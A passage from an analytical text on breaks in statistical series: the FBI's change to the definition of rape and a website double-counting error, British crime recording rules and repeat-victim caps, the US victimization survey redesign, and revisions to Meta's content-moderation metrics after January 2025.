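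Another possible error would make the ratio somewhat too high. An incident record can list several offenses against one person, while the summary system counts one rape per victim. The FBI did not explain whether it counted a victim of both rape and sodomy once or twice.

Chance variation hardly matters with numbers this large. The formula that the health statisticians used gives the ratio a standard error of about 0.005. The bigger doubt is whether the agencies in the data were representative. Only 6,328 of the 18,415 participating agencies, about a third, reported by incident, and the National Research Council estimated that such agencies covered roughly a quarter of the US population. Their smaller share of the population suggests that large cities were underrepresented.

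The FBI cautioned that nobody had shown its incident data to be a statistically representative sample, and that individual states and agencies would probably see different increases. It was working on a representative sample with the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency, and offered 41.7% as a general guide until that sample was ready. The National Research Council's panel did not use the incident data at all because it knew of no procedure for extrapolating them to the whole country.

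### Two totals for violent crime

The FBI's main report for 2013, published in the fall of 2014, had to combine returns made under both definitions. It also had to show trends, for which it had only one year of new-definition data. The FBI dealt with this table by table:

| Type of table | Definition of rape shown | Definition used in the violent crime total |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term national trend | Old | Old |
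| Two-year comparison by region | Both, in separate columns | Old |
| Single-year figures by state | Both, in separate columns | New |
| Individual agencies | Whichever the agency used | Whichever the agency used |

If an agency switched to the new definition partway through a year, the FBI treated the agency's data for the whole year as following the new definition, even though the counts from the early months would have left out some offenses. For metropolitan areas, the FBI's software could not separate counts made under the old and new definitions, so the FBI published one figure that mixed them.

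In many states, some agencies used the old definition and some the new. The FBI converted each of these states' figures to the definition that most of its agencies used, using percentages from the incident data. Suppose agencies using the new definition reported 700 rapes in a state and those using the old one reported 300. The sum, 1,000, would not match either definition. If most agencies used the new definition, the FBI would raise the 300 by 41.7% to 425, for a state total of 1,125. If most used the old one, it would cut the 700 by 29.4% (11,256 ÷ 38,250) to 494, for a total of 794.

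Because the majority was counted by agency rather than by population or offenses, many small police departments could put a state in the old-definition group even if its few large cities had switched and recorded most of the rapes. The conversion also applied one national percentage to every state, although the FBI expected the true percentage to vary. A national ratio had already proved a poor fit for Wisconsin's figures on deaths from falls.

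The violent crime rate combines murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, so its 2013 value depends on which definition of rape is used. The rates in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) add up to 378.9 violent crimes per 100,000 people in 2013 under the new definition. According to Police Magazine's summary of the original 2013 report, rapes under the old definition fell 6.3% that year. Applying that drop to the 2012 rate of 26.9 gives an old-definition rape rate of about 25 and a violent crime rate of about 368. The new definition therefore raised the violent crime rate by only about 3%, because rape is a small part of the total.

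Even this may overstate the effect. According to the National Research Council, sexual assaults outside the narrow definition were counted as aggravated or lesser assaults before 2013. Moving an offense from aggravated assault to rape would not change the violent crime total. The FBI added a percentage to the rape counts of states still using the old definition. Its description of the method mentions no matching cut in aggravated assault, so the total may have included some offenses twice.

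### The end of the old count and the double counting

Agencies could report under both definitions for four years. In 2016 the FBI's director approved a recommendation to stop collecting old-definition data starting in 2017, according to the FBI's *"Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2024" Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). After that, only the table of long-term national trends still used the old definition. The FBI presumably converted newer data to get those later figures, since it no longer asked agencies for them.

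Old-definition counts also remained on the FBI's data website, the Crime Data Explorer, where they caused an error that lasted for years. After the FBI released its report for 2023, users raised concerns about the number of rapes on the site. The FBI found that the site had been adding the old-definition count to the new-definition count, so every offense that met both definitions was counted twice.

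The FBI told state officials about the error in October 2024, in a notice that the Illinois State Police's *Updated Rape Information on the CDE* (2024) reprinted with these figures:

| Year | Corrected count | Old-definition count added in error | Shown on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 130,236 | 44,739 | 174,975 |
| 2018 | 137,421 | 50,682 | 188,103 |
| 2019 | 135,364 | 57,822 | 193,186 |
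| 2020 | 123,838 | 60,885 | 184,723 |
| 2021 | 110,503 | 80,361 | 190,864 |
| 2022 | 133,295 | 82,301 | 215,596 |
| 2023 | 120,437 | 78,250 | 198,687 |

Over the seven years, the website showed 1,346,134 rapes when the correct number was 891,094, an excess of 51%. The excess reversed the trend because it grew from 34% in 2017 to 65% in 2023. Rapes rose by 14% between those years on the website but fell by 8% in the corrected figures.

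The excess probably grew because more agencies were moving to incident records, from which a computer can produce an old-definition count without anyone filling in an extra line. For the same reason, the column of old-definition counts cannot replace the discontinued series. Its 75% rise between 2017 and 2023 reflects changes in how agencies reported more than changes in how often rape occurred. The corrected counts do not give a reliable trend either, because they depend on which agencies sent data each year, and many sent none in 2021.

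In November 2024 the FBI changed the website to show only the old definition for years before 2013, both definitions for 2013–2017 and only the new one after that. The double counting had not affected the FBI's published trends, annual tables or violent crime totals, but it had inflated the website's rape counts by up to 73%, the excess in 2021. The Council on Criminal Justice's *When Crime Statistics Diverge* describes how unexplained FBI revisions that same season led some people to question the integrity of the data. For the double counting, state officials at least received the wrong and right values side by side.

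### The switch to incident records in 2021

The FBI decided in 2016 to retire the summary system, and on January 1, 2021 it stopped accepting monthly totals. If every agency had then reported individual incidents, the next redefinition would have been much easier to handle, because the FBI could have recounted the whole country's offenses under any rule that the recorded details allowed.

Many police departments worried that the new system would make crime appear to rise because it drops the Hierarchy Rule. The effect is small for most crimes. In a report for Congress, *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)*, Hanson (2021) cites a 2014 FBI comparison in which dropping the rule raised the combined count of major crimes by 2.1%. The count of vehicle thefts rose by 2.7%, but the count of rapes rose by less than 0.1% because only homicide ranks above rape under the rule.

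Missing agencies damaged the series far more. Reporting to the FBI is voluntary, and one estimate put the cost of the new system at $130,000 to $200,000 for Anderson, South Carolina, a town of about 27,000 people. Hanson found that in 2019 seven states, including California, New York and Florida, had no agencies in the incident system, and that in Texas the agencies using it covered only 23% of the population.

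More than 11,500 agencies sent incident data for 2021, but this was too few to represent the country by the FBI's usual methods. The FBI classes 87 jurisdictions as large, generally cities with at least 250,000 people, and only 61 of them took part. The FBI published a reduced version of its traditional report, without the usual comparisons over five, ten and twenty years.

To fill the gap, the FBI worked with the Bureau of Justice Statistics on a new way of estimating national figures from incident data alone. Statisticians gave each reporting agency a weight so that it could stand in for similar agencies that had not reported. Only a large city could represent another large city, and they adjusted the weights to reflect the missing cities' typical numbers of murders, rapes, robberies and other major crimes. The method can produce a reasonable estimate for a year with many gaps, but it cannot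 make that year comparable with earlier ones, which the FBI estimated differently from much fuller returns. Surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered did not depend on the switch, so they offered a separate measure.

The FBI partly reversed course for 2022 and again accepted monthly totals from agencies that had not switched to incident-based reporting. By 2025, agencies that reported by incident covered 89.5% of the population, and those on the summary system covered another 6.7%. For its main series, the FBI converts the incident records back into the summary format, with one offense per incident, so that the new data continue the old series. The Bureau of Justice Statistics publishes a separate annual series based only on incident records and announced the second edition in *BJS releases reports on violent and property crime in the United States* (2026). The FBI describes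 the two sets of estimates as analogous and does not treat either as more accurate.

### The series in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the FBI removed the old definition from its last table. Its violent crime totals for 2013 onward now include rape under the new definition, while the totals for 2012 and earlier still use the old one. The FBI presented this as streamlining, and it ended the confusion of having two totals for the same year, but it also put a break in the violent crime series between 2012 and 2013. With the old definition in both years, violent crime per person fell by about 5% from 2012 to 2013. In the current figures, it falls by 2%, from 386.9 to 378.9 per 100,000.

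The FBI's report of August 2026 draws rape as one line from 2006 to 2025:

| | 2006 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapes per 100,000 people | 29.8 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 36.5 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 43.1 | 36.1 |

The rate jumps by 36% between 2012 and 2013, although rapes under the old definition fell by 6.3%. Combining that fall with the recount's ratio of 1.417 gives a rise of about 33%, so the new definition would account for most of the jump. Later updates to the data or differences between agencies could account for the rest. Yet the accompanying text says rape rates began to rise in 2013, and only a footnote mentions that the definition changed then. Another footnote warns that the 2021 estimates are not comparable with those for other years, but the line still includes them.

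On a consistent definition, 2025 probably had the lowest rate of reported rape in the whole twenty years. The report also calls the 2025 rate the lowest since 2012, which implies that rape was less common in 2012, but multiplying by the recount's ratio of 1.417 raises the 2012 rate to 38.1 and the lowest earlier rate, that of 2011, to 38.0. Both are above the 2025 rate of 36.1, as they would be with any ratio above 1.35. The conclusion is not certain, because the ratio comes from unrepresentative agencies and a single year, and the mix of offenses in 2011 may have been different.

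Comparisons between years since 2013 avoid this problem, except those that include 2021. For example, the estimated number of rapes fell 7.6% from 2024 to 2025, and both estimates use the new definition.

The FBI could now produce a much better ratio than it had in 2013. Its incident records still distinguish rape, sodomy and assault with an object, and still include the victim's sex, but they now cover nearly nine-tenths of the population instead of a quarter. A recount would need no extra work from the police. It would give the ratio for recent years, and the FBI could use the older incident files to check how much the ratio has changed since 2013.

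## Crime surveys and recording rules in Britain and the United States

Police figures cover only the crimes that people report and officers record. To measure the rest, governments run household surveys, in which interviewers ask a random sample of people what crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. The US National Crime Victimization Survey dates from the early 1970s. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, formerly the British Crime Survey, has figures going back to 1981.

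A crime survey's trend can stay comparable when police recording rules change, because survey staff classify each incident from the victim's answers, using the survey's own definitions. If a police force starts recording more of the assaults that people report, its count rises, but victims still give interviewers the same answers. The survey also uses the same classification everywhere. *Second Major Redesign of the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS)* gives the example of an armed assault by a 17-year-old, which in theory goes into the same category in Syracuse, St. Louis and San Diego, while 18,000 local police agencies follow their own laws and policies.

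Surveys also fail to detect some crimes. They cannot count murders, and many people decline to take part. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, report that 53% of eligible US households completed interviews. People also withhold things from interviewers. The Office for National Statistics (2019), which publishes the survey for England and Wales, reports that in the year to March 2018, only 12% of people who reported domestic force in a self-completed section also reported domestic violence face to face. Such gaps have little effect on the trend if they stay about the same size.

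### Two changes to police recording

In April 1998 the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing in England and Wales, substantially revised its rules for counting crimes. In April 2002 every police force there adopted the National Crime Recording Standard, which chief police officers had drawn up to make forces record crime more consistently and give more weight to the victim's account. The two changes added new categories to the total and led the police to record more of the crimes that people reported.

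According to a minister's answer in Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, the 1998 rules raised total recorded crime by an estimated 14%, and the 2002 standard raised it by an estimated 10% in its first year. Together, these changes would have raised recorded crime by about 25% even if the amount of crime had stayed the same (1.14 × 1.10 = 1.254).

For 2002/03, the adjusted police figures agree well with the survey. *Crime in England and Wales* (Simmons and Dodd, 2003) reports that recorded crime fell 3% after allowing for the new standard, while crime measured by the survey fell 2%. Without the allowance, recorded crime would have risen about 7% (0.97 × 1.10 = 1.067).

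Over a longer period the two sources disagree, even after adjustment. Another ministerial answer, in Hansard's *Recorded crime*, says recorded crime was broadly unchanged between 1997–98 and 2002–03 on a like-for-like basis. The survey shows a 25% fall between 1997 and 2002/03. The Home Office's *Crime in England and Wales 2009/10* attributes the divergence to changes in recording, but the like-for-like comparison was supposed to have removed their effect. Perhaps the official estimates of that effect were too small, or victims had become more willing to go to the police. The two sources also cover somewhat different crimes.

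### The loss of a quality label

The 2002 standard came with audits to check that police forces followed it. Sir Andrew Dilnot, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, later told Parliament's Public Administration Select Committee that the authority had long been concerned about the lack of regular audits since 2007–08. In late 2013, serving and former officers told members of Parliament that some forces routinely manipulated their figures, leaving some offenses under-reported, according to Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014).

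In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the National Statistics label, a mark of quality, from police recorded crime. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Police crime figures can't be trusted* reports that the authority cited "accumulating evidence" that the underlying data might not be reliable. The Office for National Statistics had to meet 16 requirements to get the label back. The Crime Survey for England and Wales kept its label throughout.

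A written rule can therefore stay the same while people gradually change how they apply it, and no note in a table will mark the break. Police and survey figures had been diverging for a decade before the label was removed. Such a gap gives auditors a reason to investigate, though it does not prove that the police were at fault. Fixing poor recording also distorts the trend, because the count rises when officers start recording crimes properly.

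Having two series also has a political drawback. The UK Statistics Authority's *Overcoming barriers to trust in crime statistics* calls both essential for a full picture, but warns that they let people quote selectively.

### Adding fraud to the survey

The survey for England and Wales also has breaks in its data series. Its interviewers began asking about fraud and computer misuse, such as hacking, in October 2015. Before then, the headline total left those crimes out. With them included, the total for the year to March 2018 was 10.7 million incidents.

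Without fraud and computer misuse, the total was probably about 6 or 7 million. The Office for National Statistics says violence typically makes up 20–25% of the total excluding those offences, and it estimated 1.4 million violent incidents that year, which implies a total of between 5.7 and 7.1 million. Adding the new questions therefore raised the headline figure by between 50% and 90%. Comparing the new total with an old one would show a large apparent rise in crime, just as adding a harm category to an AI model's composite score can move the score when the model has not changed.

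To keep the long series going, the office still publishes a total without fraud and computer misuse, which it uses for long-term trends. On this measure, crime peaked in 1995, fell for years and then leveled off. The total that includes those offenses starts when the survey added questions about them, and its first year, to March 2016, has only partial data.

The FBI could recount some incidents under its new definition of rape, but the office had no old answers about fraud to reclassify. It is too late to interview a random sample of people about the frauds they suffered in 1995. The long series is comparable over time but omits between a third and a half of the crime the survey now measures, and it cannot show whether fraud was growing while burglary and car theft fell.

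### Counting repeat victims

Some people suffer the same crime repeatedly, in similar circumstances and probably at the hands of the same offender. From the start, the survey for England and Wales counted no more than five incidents in such a series. A woman who reported 20 assaults by her partner added five to the count.

The cap was meant to stop a few respondents from swinging the national figure. An explanation on Lancaster University's website gives the example of a sample that includes three people who suffer domestic abuse every day. Their 1,095 incidents, scaled up to the whole population, could come to a million crimes. If the next year's sample happened to include nobody like them, the estimate would fall by a million.

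But the cap hid much of the violence that women suffer at home. In the year to March 2017, women experienced 74% of domestic violence incidents under the cap and 84% without it. After a review and a consultation, the Office for National Statistics replaced the fixed limit in January 2019. The new rule works as follows:

- For each type of crime, statisticians pool three years of data and find the 98th percentile, the number of incidents that all but the top 2% of series stay at or below.
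- Any series longer than that counts as that number, and so does one where the victim answered "too many to remember".
- If the 98th percentile is below five, the limit stays at five.

The limit did not change for most crimes, but for violence it has ranged from 9 to 20. The office also trimmed some of the weights that scale the sample up to the population, to make the estimates less volatile.

The office then recalculated the series back to 1981. It could do so because staff had applied the old cap when processing the answers, not during the interviews, so the data still held the higher counts. The recalculation raised estimates of total crime, excluding fraud and computer misuse, by an average of 2.8% a year from the year to March 2002 on, and hardly changed the trend. It raised the estimate of violence by 6% for the year to March 2009 and by 32% for the year to March 2015. A single comparability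 ratio would have misstated the effect in one or both of those years, so the office was right to recalculate from the original data.

The new limit creates a smaller problem because it changes from year to year. For violence, it was 20 in the year to March 2015 and 14 a year later, so the woman who reported 20 assaults would have added 20 to one year's count and 14 to the next. Between those years, violence without injury rose 9% under the old rule and fell 6% under the new one, though neither change was statistically significant. The office takes this as evidence that the new series tracks repeat violence better. That is partly true, since the limit fell because victims reported fewer repeats, but the lower limit itself also caused some of the 6% fall.

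Critics wanted to abolish the cap. Towers, Walby and Francis, in *Response to "Consultation on methodology for addressing high frequency repeat victimisation"*, argued that the proposal merely moved the cap and that capping produces inaccurate estimates. The 2017 figures support them, as the new rule raised women's estimated share of domestic violence only from 74% to 76%. A later study, reported in Police Professional's *Government statistics significantly underestimate VAWG, study finds*, calculated that the official statistics still understate serious domestic violence against women by 59% and against men by 5%.

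The office defends capping by arguing that uncapped figures are poor for tracking trends. Using them, it could have reported rises or falls of 30–40% in violence that were not statistically significant. It therefore publishes uncapped estimates separately, with their margins of error. It seems reasonable to use the capped series to track the direction of violence and the uncapped one to estimate how much there is and who suffers it.

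According to the data archive's entry for the *British Crime Survey, 1984*, the survey's raw files from 2017–18 on use the new cap but keep the old variable names, and they are not comparable with years before 2012–13. A researcher who joined the files by variable name would reintroduce the break that the office had removed from its published series.

### Two questionnaires in one year

The US survey has changed its questionnaire twice. The first redesign, in 1992, added prompts to help people remember crimes. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, responded to that break by starting a new trend. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, use only data collected since the redesign, so their trend begins in 1993 and leaves out the survey's first two decades. They also warn against comparing 2006 with any other year, because of changes to that year's survey.

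For the second redesign, the bureau rewrote the whole questionnaire, including the opening questions about whether someone has been a victim and the detailed report on each incident. Throughout 2024, it gave the old questionnaire to a random half of the addresses in each sampling area and the new one to the other half. It moved entirely to the new questionnaire in January 2025.

The table compares Tapp and Coen's results from the old questionnaire with Truman and Tapp's from the new one. Rates are per 1,000 people aged 12 or over for violent crimes and per 1,000 households for property crimes. The last two columns come from the old questionnaire and show the share of incidents that victims said they or someone else had reported to the police.

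| Crime | Old version, 2024 | New version, 2024 | Ratio | Reported, 2023 | Reported, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 23.3 | 28.7 | 1.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 46% | 24% |
| Robbery | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 4.7 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 14.4 | 18.8 | 1.3 | 41% | 40% |
| All property crime | 97.6 | 138.0 | 1.4 | 30% | 30% |
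| Burglary and trespassing | 12.0 | 14.0 | 1.2 | 43% | 41% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 6.3 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 72% | 75% |
| Other theft | 79.3 | 104.6 | 1.3 | 25% | 25% |
| Vandalism | not included | 10.4 | – | – | – |

The new questionnaire produced a violent crime rate 23% higher than the old one did, and a property crime rate 41% higher. About a quarter of the property gap comes from vandalism, which the old total did not include. Without vandalism, the new property rate is 127.6, or 31% higher.

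The crime analyst Jeff Asher, in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (2026), observes that the gap is generally larger for crimes that often go unreported. That fits the 2024 reporting shares fairly well, apart from motor vehicle theft. It fits the 2023 shares much less well, because victims reported robbery and rape at similar rates that year, yet the new questionnaire raised only the rape figure. The pattern may be real, but the evidence for it is weak because it covers only seven types of crime and the reporting shares change so much between years.

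These ratios are much less precise than the ones for causes of death. Interviewers can't give one person both versions of a questionnaire without the first affecting the answers to the second, so the survey compares two groups of people, each with its own sampling error. The new violent crime rate has a standard error of 1.89. If the old rate was about as uncertain, the gap of 5.4 between them has a standard error of 2.7 (√(1.89² + 1.89²)), so the gap is only about twice its standard error. On the same assumption, the property crime gap is about eight times its standard error.

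Even so, random assignment can separate the effect of a new questionnaire from real changes in crime, which a before-and-after comparison cannot. Both halves of the sample lived in the same areas and answered in the same year, and chance alone decided who got which version. Any difference between their answers must therefore come from the questionnaire or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how much chance is likely to contribute. Statistics Netherlands could not make that calculation in 2005, when it changed its survey without running the old and new versions side by side.

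Suppose the US bureau had also switched without an overlap, using the old questionnaire in 2024 and the new one in 2025. Property crime would have appeared to rise 14%, from 97.6 to 111.2 per 1,000 households. With the new questionnaire in both years, it fell 19%, from 138.0 to 111.2. Violent crime would have appeared to rise 10%, from 23.3 to 25.7, but the new questionnaire shows a 10% fall, which is within sampling error.

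The overlap made the 2024 estimates less certain. The half of the sample that Tapp and Coen used had 109,341 people, compared with about 240,000 in a normal year, and halving a sample raises its standard errors by roughly 40%. The bureau accepted this for a year and kept the total sample at its usual size.

That uncertainty matters for the most widely quoted result, a fall of about 25% in violent crime in 2025. The Justice Department called it the largest since 1973, according to CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026). The 25% excludes simple assault, the most common violent crime. The rate for other violent crime fell from 9.9 to 7.4 per 1,000, a drop of 2.5 with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 4.7 if the two years' errors are independent. No interviews took place in October and November 2025 because federal funding had lapsed, so the bureau gave extra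 weight to the other four months of that half-year. The comparison back to 1973 also spans three different questionnaires.

The split sample can't show which questionnaire is more accurate. The extra incidents may be crimes that victims used to forget, or some may be events that do not meet the definition. The split sample also can't show which of the many changes to the questionnaire produced the extra incidents.

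The split was meant partly to help the Bureau of Justice Statistics decide whether to adjust the historical trend, according to *National Crime Victimization Survey*, its filing on the survey's design. For now, the bureau tells users that the new estimates are not comparable with the old ones. An analyst who wanted a rough link could divide the 2025 property crime rate without vandalism, 102.0, by the 2024 ratio of 1.31. That gives about 78 on the old scale, down from 97.6 in 2024, with a margin of at least several points either way. The link would be weaker for 2026 and later, because the bureau has stopped using the old questionnaire and cannot check whether the ratio still holds.

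## Meta's reports on rule-breaking content

Social media companies also publish counts of harm by category, but unlike the police, they write the rules that define the harms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began its Community Standards Enforcement Report in May 2018 with six types of content. By the end of 2021, the report covered 14 policy areas on Facebook and 12 on Instagram, including hate speech, bullying and terrorist propaganda. One of its measures, prevalence, works somewhat like a crime survey, while other measures are closer to police records because they count only what the company found and acted on.

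### Sampled views and removed posts

Prevalence is the estimated number of views of rule-breaking content divided by the estimated number of all content views. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* describes the method as it stood in late 2021. Staff drew a sample of views, at least two reviewers labeled each one, and a third settled any disagreement. A prevalence of 0.18% to 0.20% for nudity would mean that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views showed content that broke the nudity rules. For very rare categories, such as terrorism, Meta gave only an upper limit. YouTube publishes a similar measure.

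The sample consists of views, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter it than a post seen once. Facebook (2019) compared this to sampling air to measure the concentration of a pollutant. The estimate includes posts that the company found too late, reviewed too slowly, wrongly left up or never found.

Views of violating content are so rare that the sample has to be large. To estimate a prevalence of 0.065% to within 0.005 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a company would need a simple random sample of about a million views. Stratified sampling, which Meta also uses, can reduce that number by drawing more heavily on some kinds of views and weighting the results.

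"Content actioned" is the number of pieces of content that Meta removes, covers with a warning or otherwise acts on. The total depends on arbitrary counting rules. For example, a removed post with four photos counts as five pieces on Facebook but one on Instagram. If a post breaks several rules, Meta counts it under only one of them, usually the most severe, much as the FBI's Hierarchy Rule did for crimes. The proactive rate is the share of actioned content that Meta found before users reported it.

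The three measures can give very different impressions of the same category, as Meta's figures for Facebook in the last quarter of 2021 show:

| Category | Prevalence | Content actioned | Proactive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02–0.03% | 17.4 million | 95.9% |
| Bullying and harassment | 0.11–0.12% | 8.2 million | 58.8% |
| Violent and graphic content | 0.03–0.04% | 25.2 million | 99.5% |

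Meta acted on twice as much hate speech as bullying, but users saw bullying four to five times as often. The proactive rate leaves out content that nobody found, so it can be close to 100% while a lot of harmful content stays up. Facebook (2021) acknowledged this when it reported that the rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, and it called prevalence its most important metric.

Prevalence also has an advantage for tracking trends. If Meta cuts back its automated detection, content actioned falls even if users post as much harmful material as before. Prevalence should rise, because more of the material stays up and reviewers label a sample of views whether or not anyone has reported the content. But reviewers apply the rules in force at the time, so a change in the rules, or in how reviewers interpret them, causes a break in the prevalence trend too.

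In 2018, Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance, to assess these measures. The panel's 2019 review found the metrics reasonable and compared prevalence to how law enforcement measures crime, according to Plumb's summary for the company, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*. The panel made 15 recommendations, including that Facebook publish the accuracy of its enforcement and break prevalence down by region. Meta first published a worldwide accuracy figure in December 2025.

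The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Meta's figures for late 2021 and found them fairly stated, but did not assess whether reviewers had labeled content correctly. It also noted that when Meta changes a policy or method, the effect appears in the figures for the period of the change, so earlier figures normally stay the same.

### Three entries in the corrections log

Meta sometimes revises old figures. In *Getting better at measurement*, it acknowledges that any change to its policies or methods changes the metrics, and promises to adjust past data "when feasible". It lists the adjustments in a public log, *Corrections and adjustments*, which has examples of three ways of handling a revision.

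In 2020, Meta decided that content it called "cruel and insensitive" was no longer hate speech, and it moved posts it had already acted on out of that category. It then recalculated and republished content actioned, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts for the three quarters from late 2019 to mid-2020. Meta could do this because it records which policy each piece of content violated when it acts on it. It did not recalculate prevalence or explain why it went back no further than the last quarter of 2019. If the hate speech figures for earlier quarters included such content, the recalculation only moved the break in the data back to the autumn of 2019.

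Meta released a table showing its proactive rate under both the old and new methods for the third and fourth quarters of 2022, so readers could see how much the change affected the figures. The methods differ, for example, when Meta's software flags a post, a user then reports it, and Meta removes it afterward. The old method counted that removal as proactive because the software flagged the post first, but the new method does not, because a user reported the post before Meta acted. Meta described the effect of the change as immaterial.

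Starting with the third quarter of 2023, Meta stopped counting phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money, as spam. The log notes the change but gives no estimate of how much phishing the spam total had contained. Meta acted on 1.2 billion pieces of spam on Facebook in the last quarter of 2021, so if phishing made up even 1% of a total that size, removing it would lower the count by 12 million.

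Meta did not give more information about revisions that mattered more. The same 2023 entry describes a second change to the proactive rate. Until then, when a user reported a post, Meta had treated the comments under it as reported too. Dropping that rule visibly raised the proactive rate for several categories, but the entry covers the change in one sentence and gives no old-method figures. It gives a full comparison for the first change, which made little difference.

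In 2019, Meta discovered that one of its systems had failed to log some removals of content with links if nobody tried to view the content within a week. Without those records, Meta could not work out how many removals were missing, so the affected spam figures remain minimum estimates.

### January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta narrowed its hate speech policy, renamed it "Hateful Conduct" and announced that it would do less proactive enforcement. Narrowing the policy changed what counted as a violation, while the cut in proactive enforcement affected how many violations Meta found.

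The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts, describes several of the changes to the rules in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025). Meta deleted a ban on statements denying that a protected group exists. It exempted allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation from the ban on insults. It also widened an exception that lets users call for excluding people from certain spaces on the basis of sex or gender, so that it covered bathrooms, sports and some schools.

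Comparing the two published policies would overstate how much practice changed. Meta's confidential instructions already let reviewers leave up calls for exclusion from sports, so publishing that exception changed little. The exception for bathrooms had applied only when a reviewer passed a case to a specialist team, but then became the default for all reviewers.

On enforcement, Meta kept searching proactively for illegal content and severe violations but relied more on user reports for the rest. It switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes and required others to be more certain before removing a post. These figures for Facebook come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* and The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic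 content*:

| Measure | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful content actioned | 5.8 million | 3.4 million |
| Spam actioned | 730 million | 366 million |
| Fake accounts removed | 1.4 billion | 1 billion |
| Prevalence of bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | about 0.09% |

Content actioned for hate fell 41% in one quarter. By the third quarter of 2025 it was 1.2 million, 79% below the level of late 2024. It had already fallen by two-thirds between late 2021 and late 2024, so the decline began before the new policy.

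Meta presented the results as a success, saying it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States while prevalence "remained largely unchanged for most problem areas." It named two exceptions, bullying and violent content, which implies that the prevalence of hateful conduct hardly changed.

Fewer mistakes can explain only part of the fall in removals. Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 may have been mistakes. If the rate for hate speech was similar, eliminating every mistake would have cut removals by 10–20%. The rest of the drop must have come from the narrower rules, from weaker detection or from a decline in hateful posts. At a hearing of Australia's Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion in July 2026, the commissioner asked a Meta policy director, Benjamin Good, for a plausible explanation of the 79% drop. He said he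 did not know and did not want to speculate.

The digital rights group SMEX objects that Meta measured prevalence in 2025 under the looser rules it introduced that January, so the figures are not comparable with earlier ones. This is right for hateful conduct, because a post that the old policy banned and the new one allows no longer adds to prevalence, however many people see it. Stable prevalence could therefore mean that users saw the same amount of hateful material as before, or that they saw more but Meta no longer counted some of it.

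SMEX also argues that prevalence understates harm because Meta's systems now detect fewer violations. This argument is less convincing because the estimate comes from a sample labeled by reviewers and does not depend on what the systems detect. If enforcement had weakened, a working measure would show a rise like the one in violent content, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

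The corrections log has no entry for January 2025. Its newest entry is from August 2024, and Meta last updated the page that October. In its first-quarter report, the company did partly attribute the lower removals and proactive rates to the changes, but it gave no estimate of how the new definition had affected prevalence.

The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, analyzed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta's moderation change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that AI models classified the comments and found 1,800 violent threats before the change and 7,600 after. Manual checks found that the models were about 79% accurate.

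Errors at that rate would not produce a fourfold rise unless they were concentrated in the later period. But the study does not establish that the policy caused the rise. A new president took office two weeks after the announcement, and anger at politicians may have grown for reasons unrelated to Meta. The older comments had also probably been online longer when the researchers collected them, which gave Meta and the users who wrote them more time to delete the worst. Comments to politicians are a small part of what people see on Facebook, so the result is weak evidence of overall prevalence.

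### The Oversight Board's requests

The Oversight Board responded to the January changes in April 2025, when it published decisions on 11 cases. The Board said in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had not disclosed what human rights checks, if any, it had done first. It asked Meta to assess how the new hateful conduct rules affected human rights, particularly those of LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and people in the Global Majority (broadly, countries outside the West). It wanted a progress update every six months and a public report soon. It also said Meta should examine whether relying less on automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis.

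Meta replied in June that it would "assess the feasibility" of the request about LGBTQIA+ people, according to Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024). It said that before January 7 it had considered the risks, along with safeguards such as its other policies and user reports.

The Board would count that recommendation as implemented only when Meta supplied "robust data and analysis" on whether its protective measures worked. But in the recommendations it highlighted, the Board did not ask for prevalence under both the old and new rules. Without those figures, Meta could supply data every six months and still leave the Board unable to tell whether users were seeing more of the material that the old policy had banned.

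The Board did something very close to double coding when it judged two videos about transgender people under both the old policy and the new one. No member found a violation of the new rules, but a minority thought both posts had broken the old ones. Two posts are far too few to calculate a ratio, but the split shows that people can disagree about what the old rules meant. A relabeling exercise would need reviewers who had applied those rules in practice.

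### Relabeling an old sample

Meta could have measured the break by taking its sample of views from late 2024 and having reviewers label it again under the January rules. This would be the equivalent of recoding the death certificates of 1996. The figures below are invented to show how it would work, with hateful views per 100,000:

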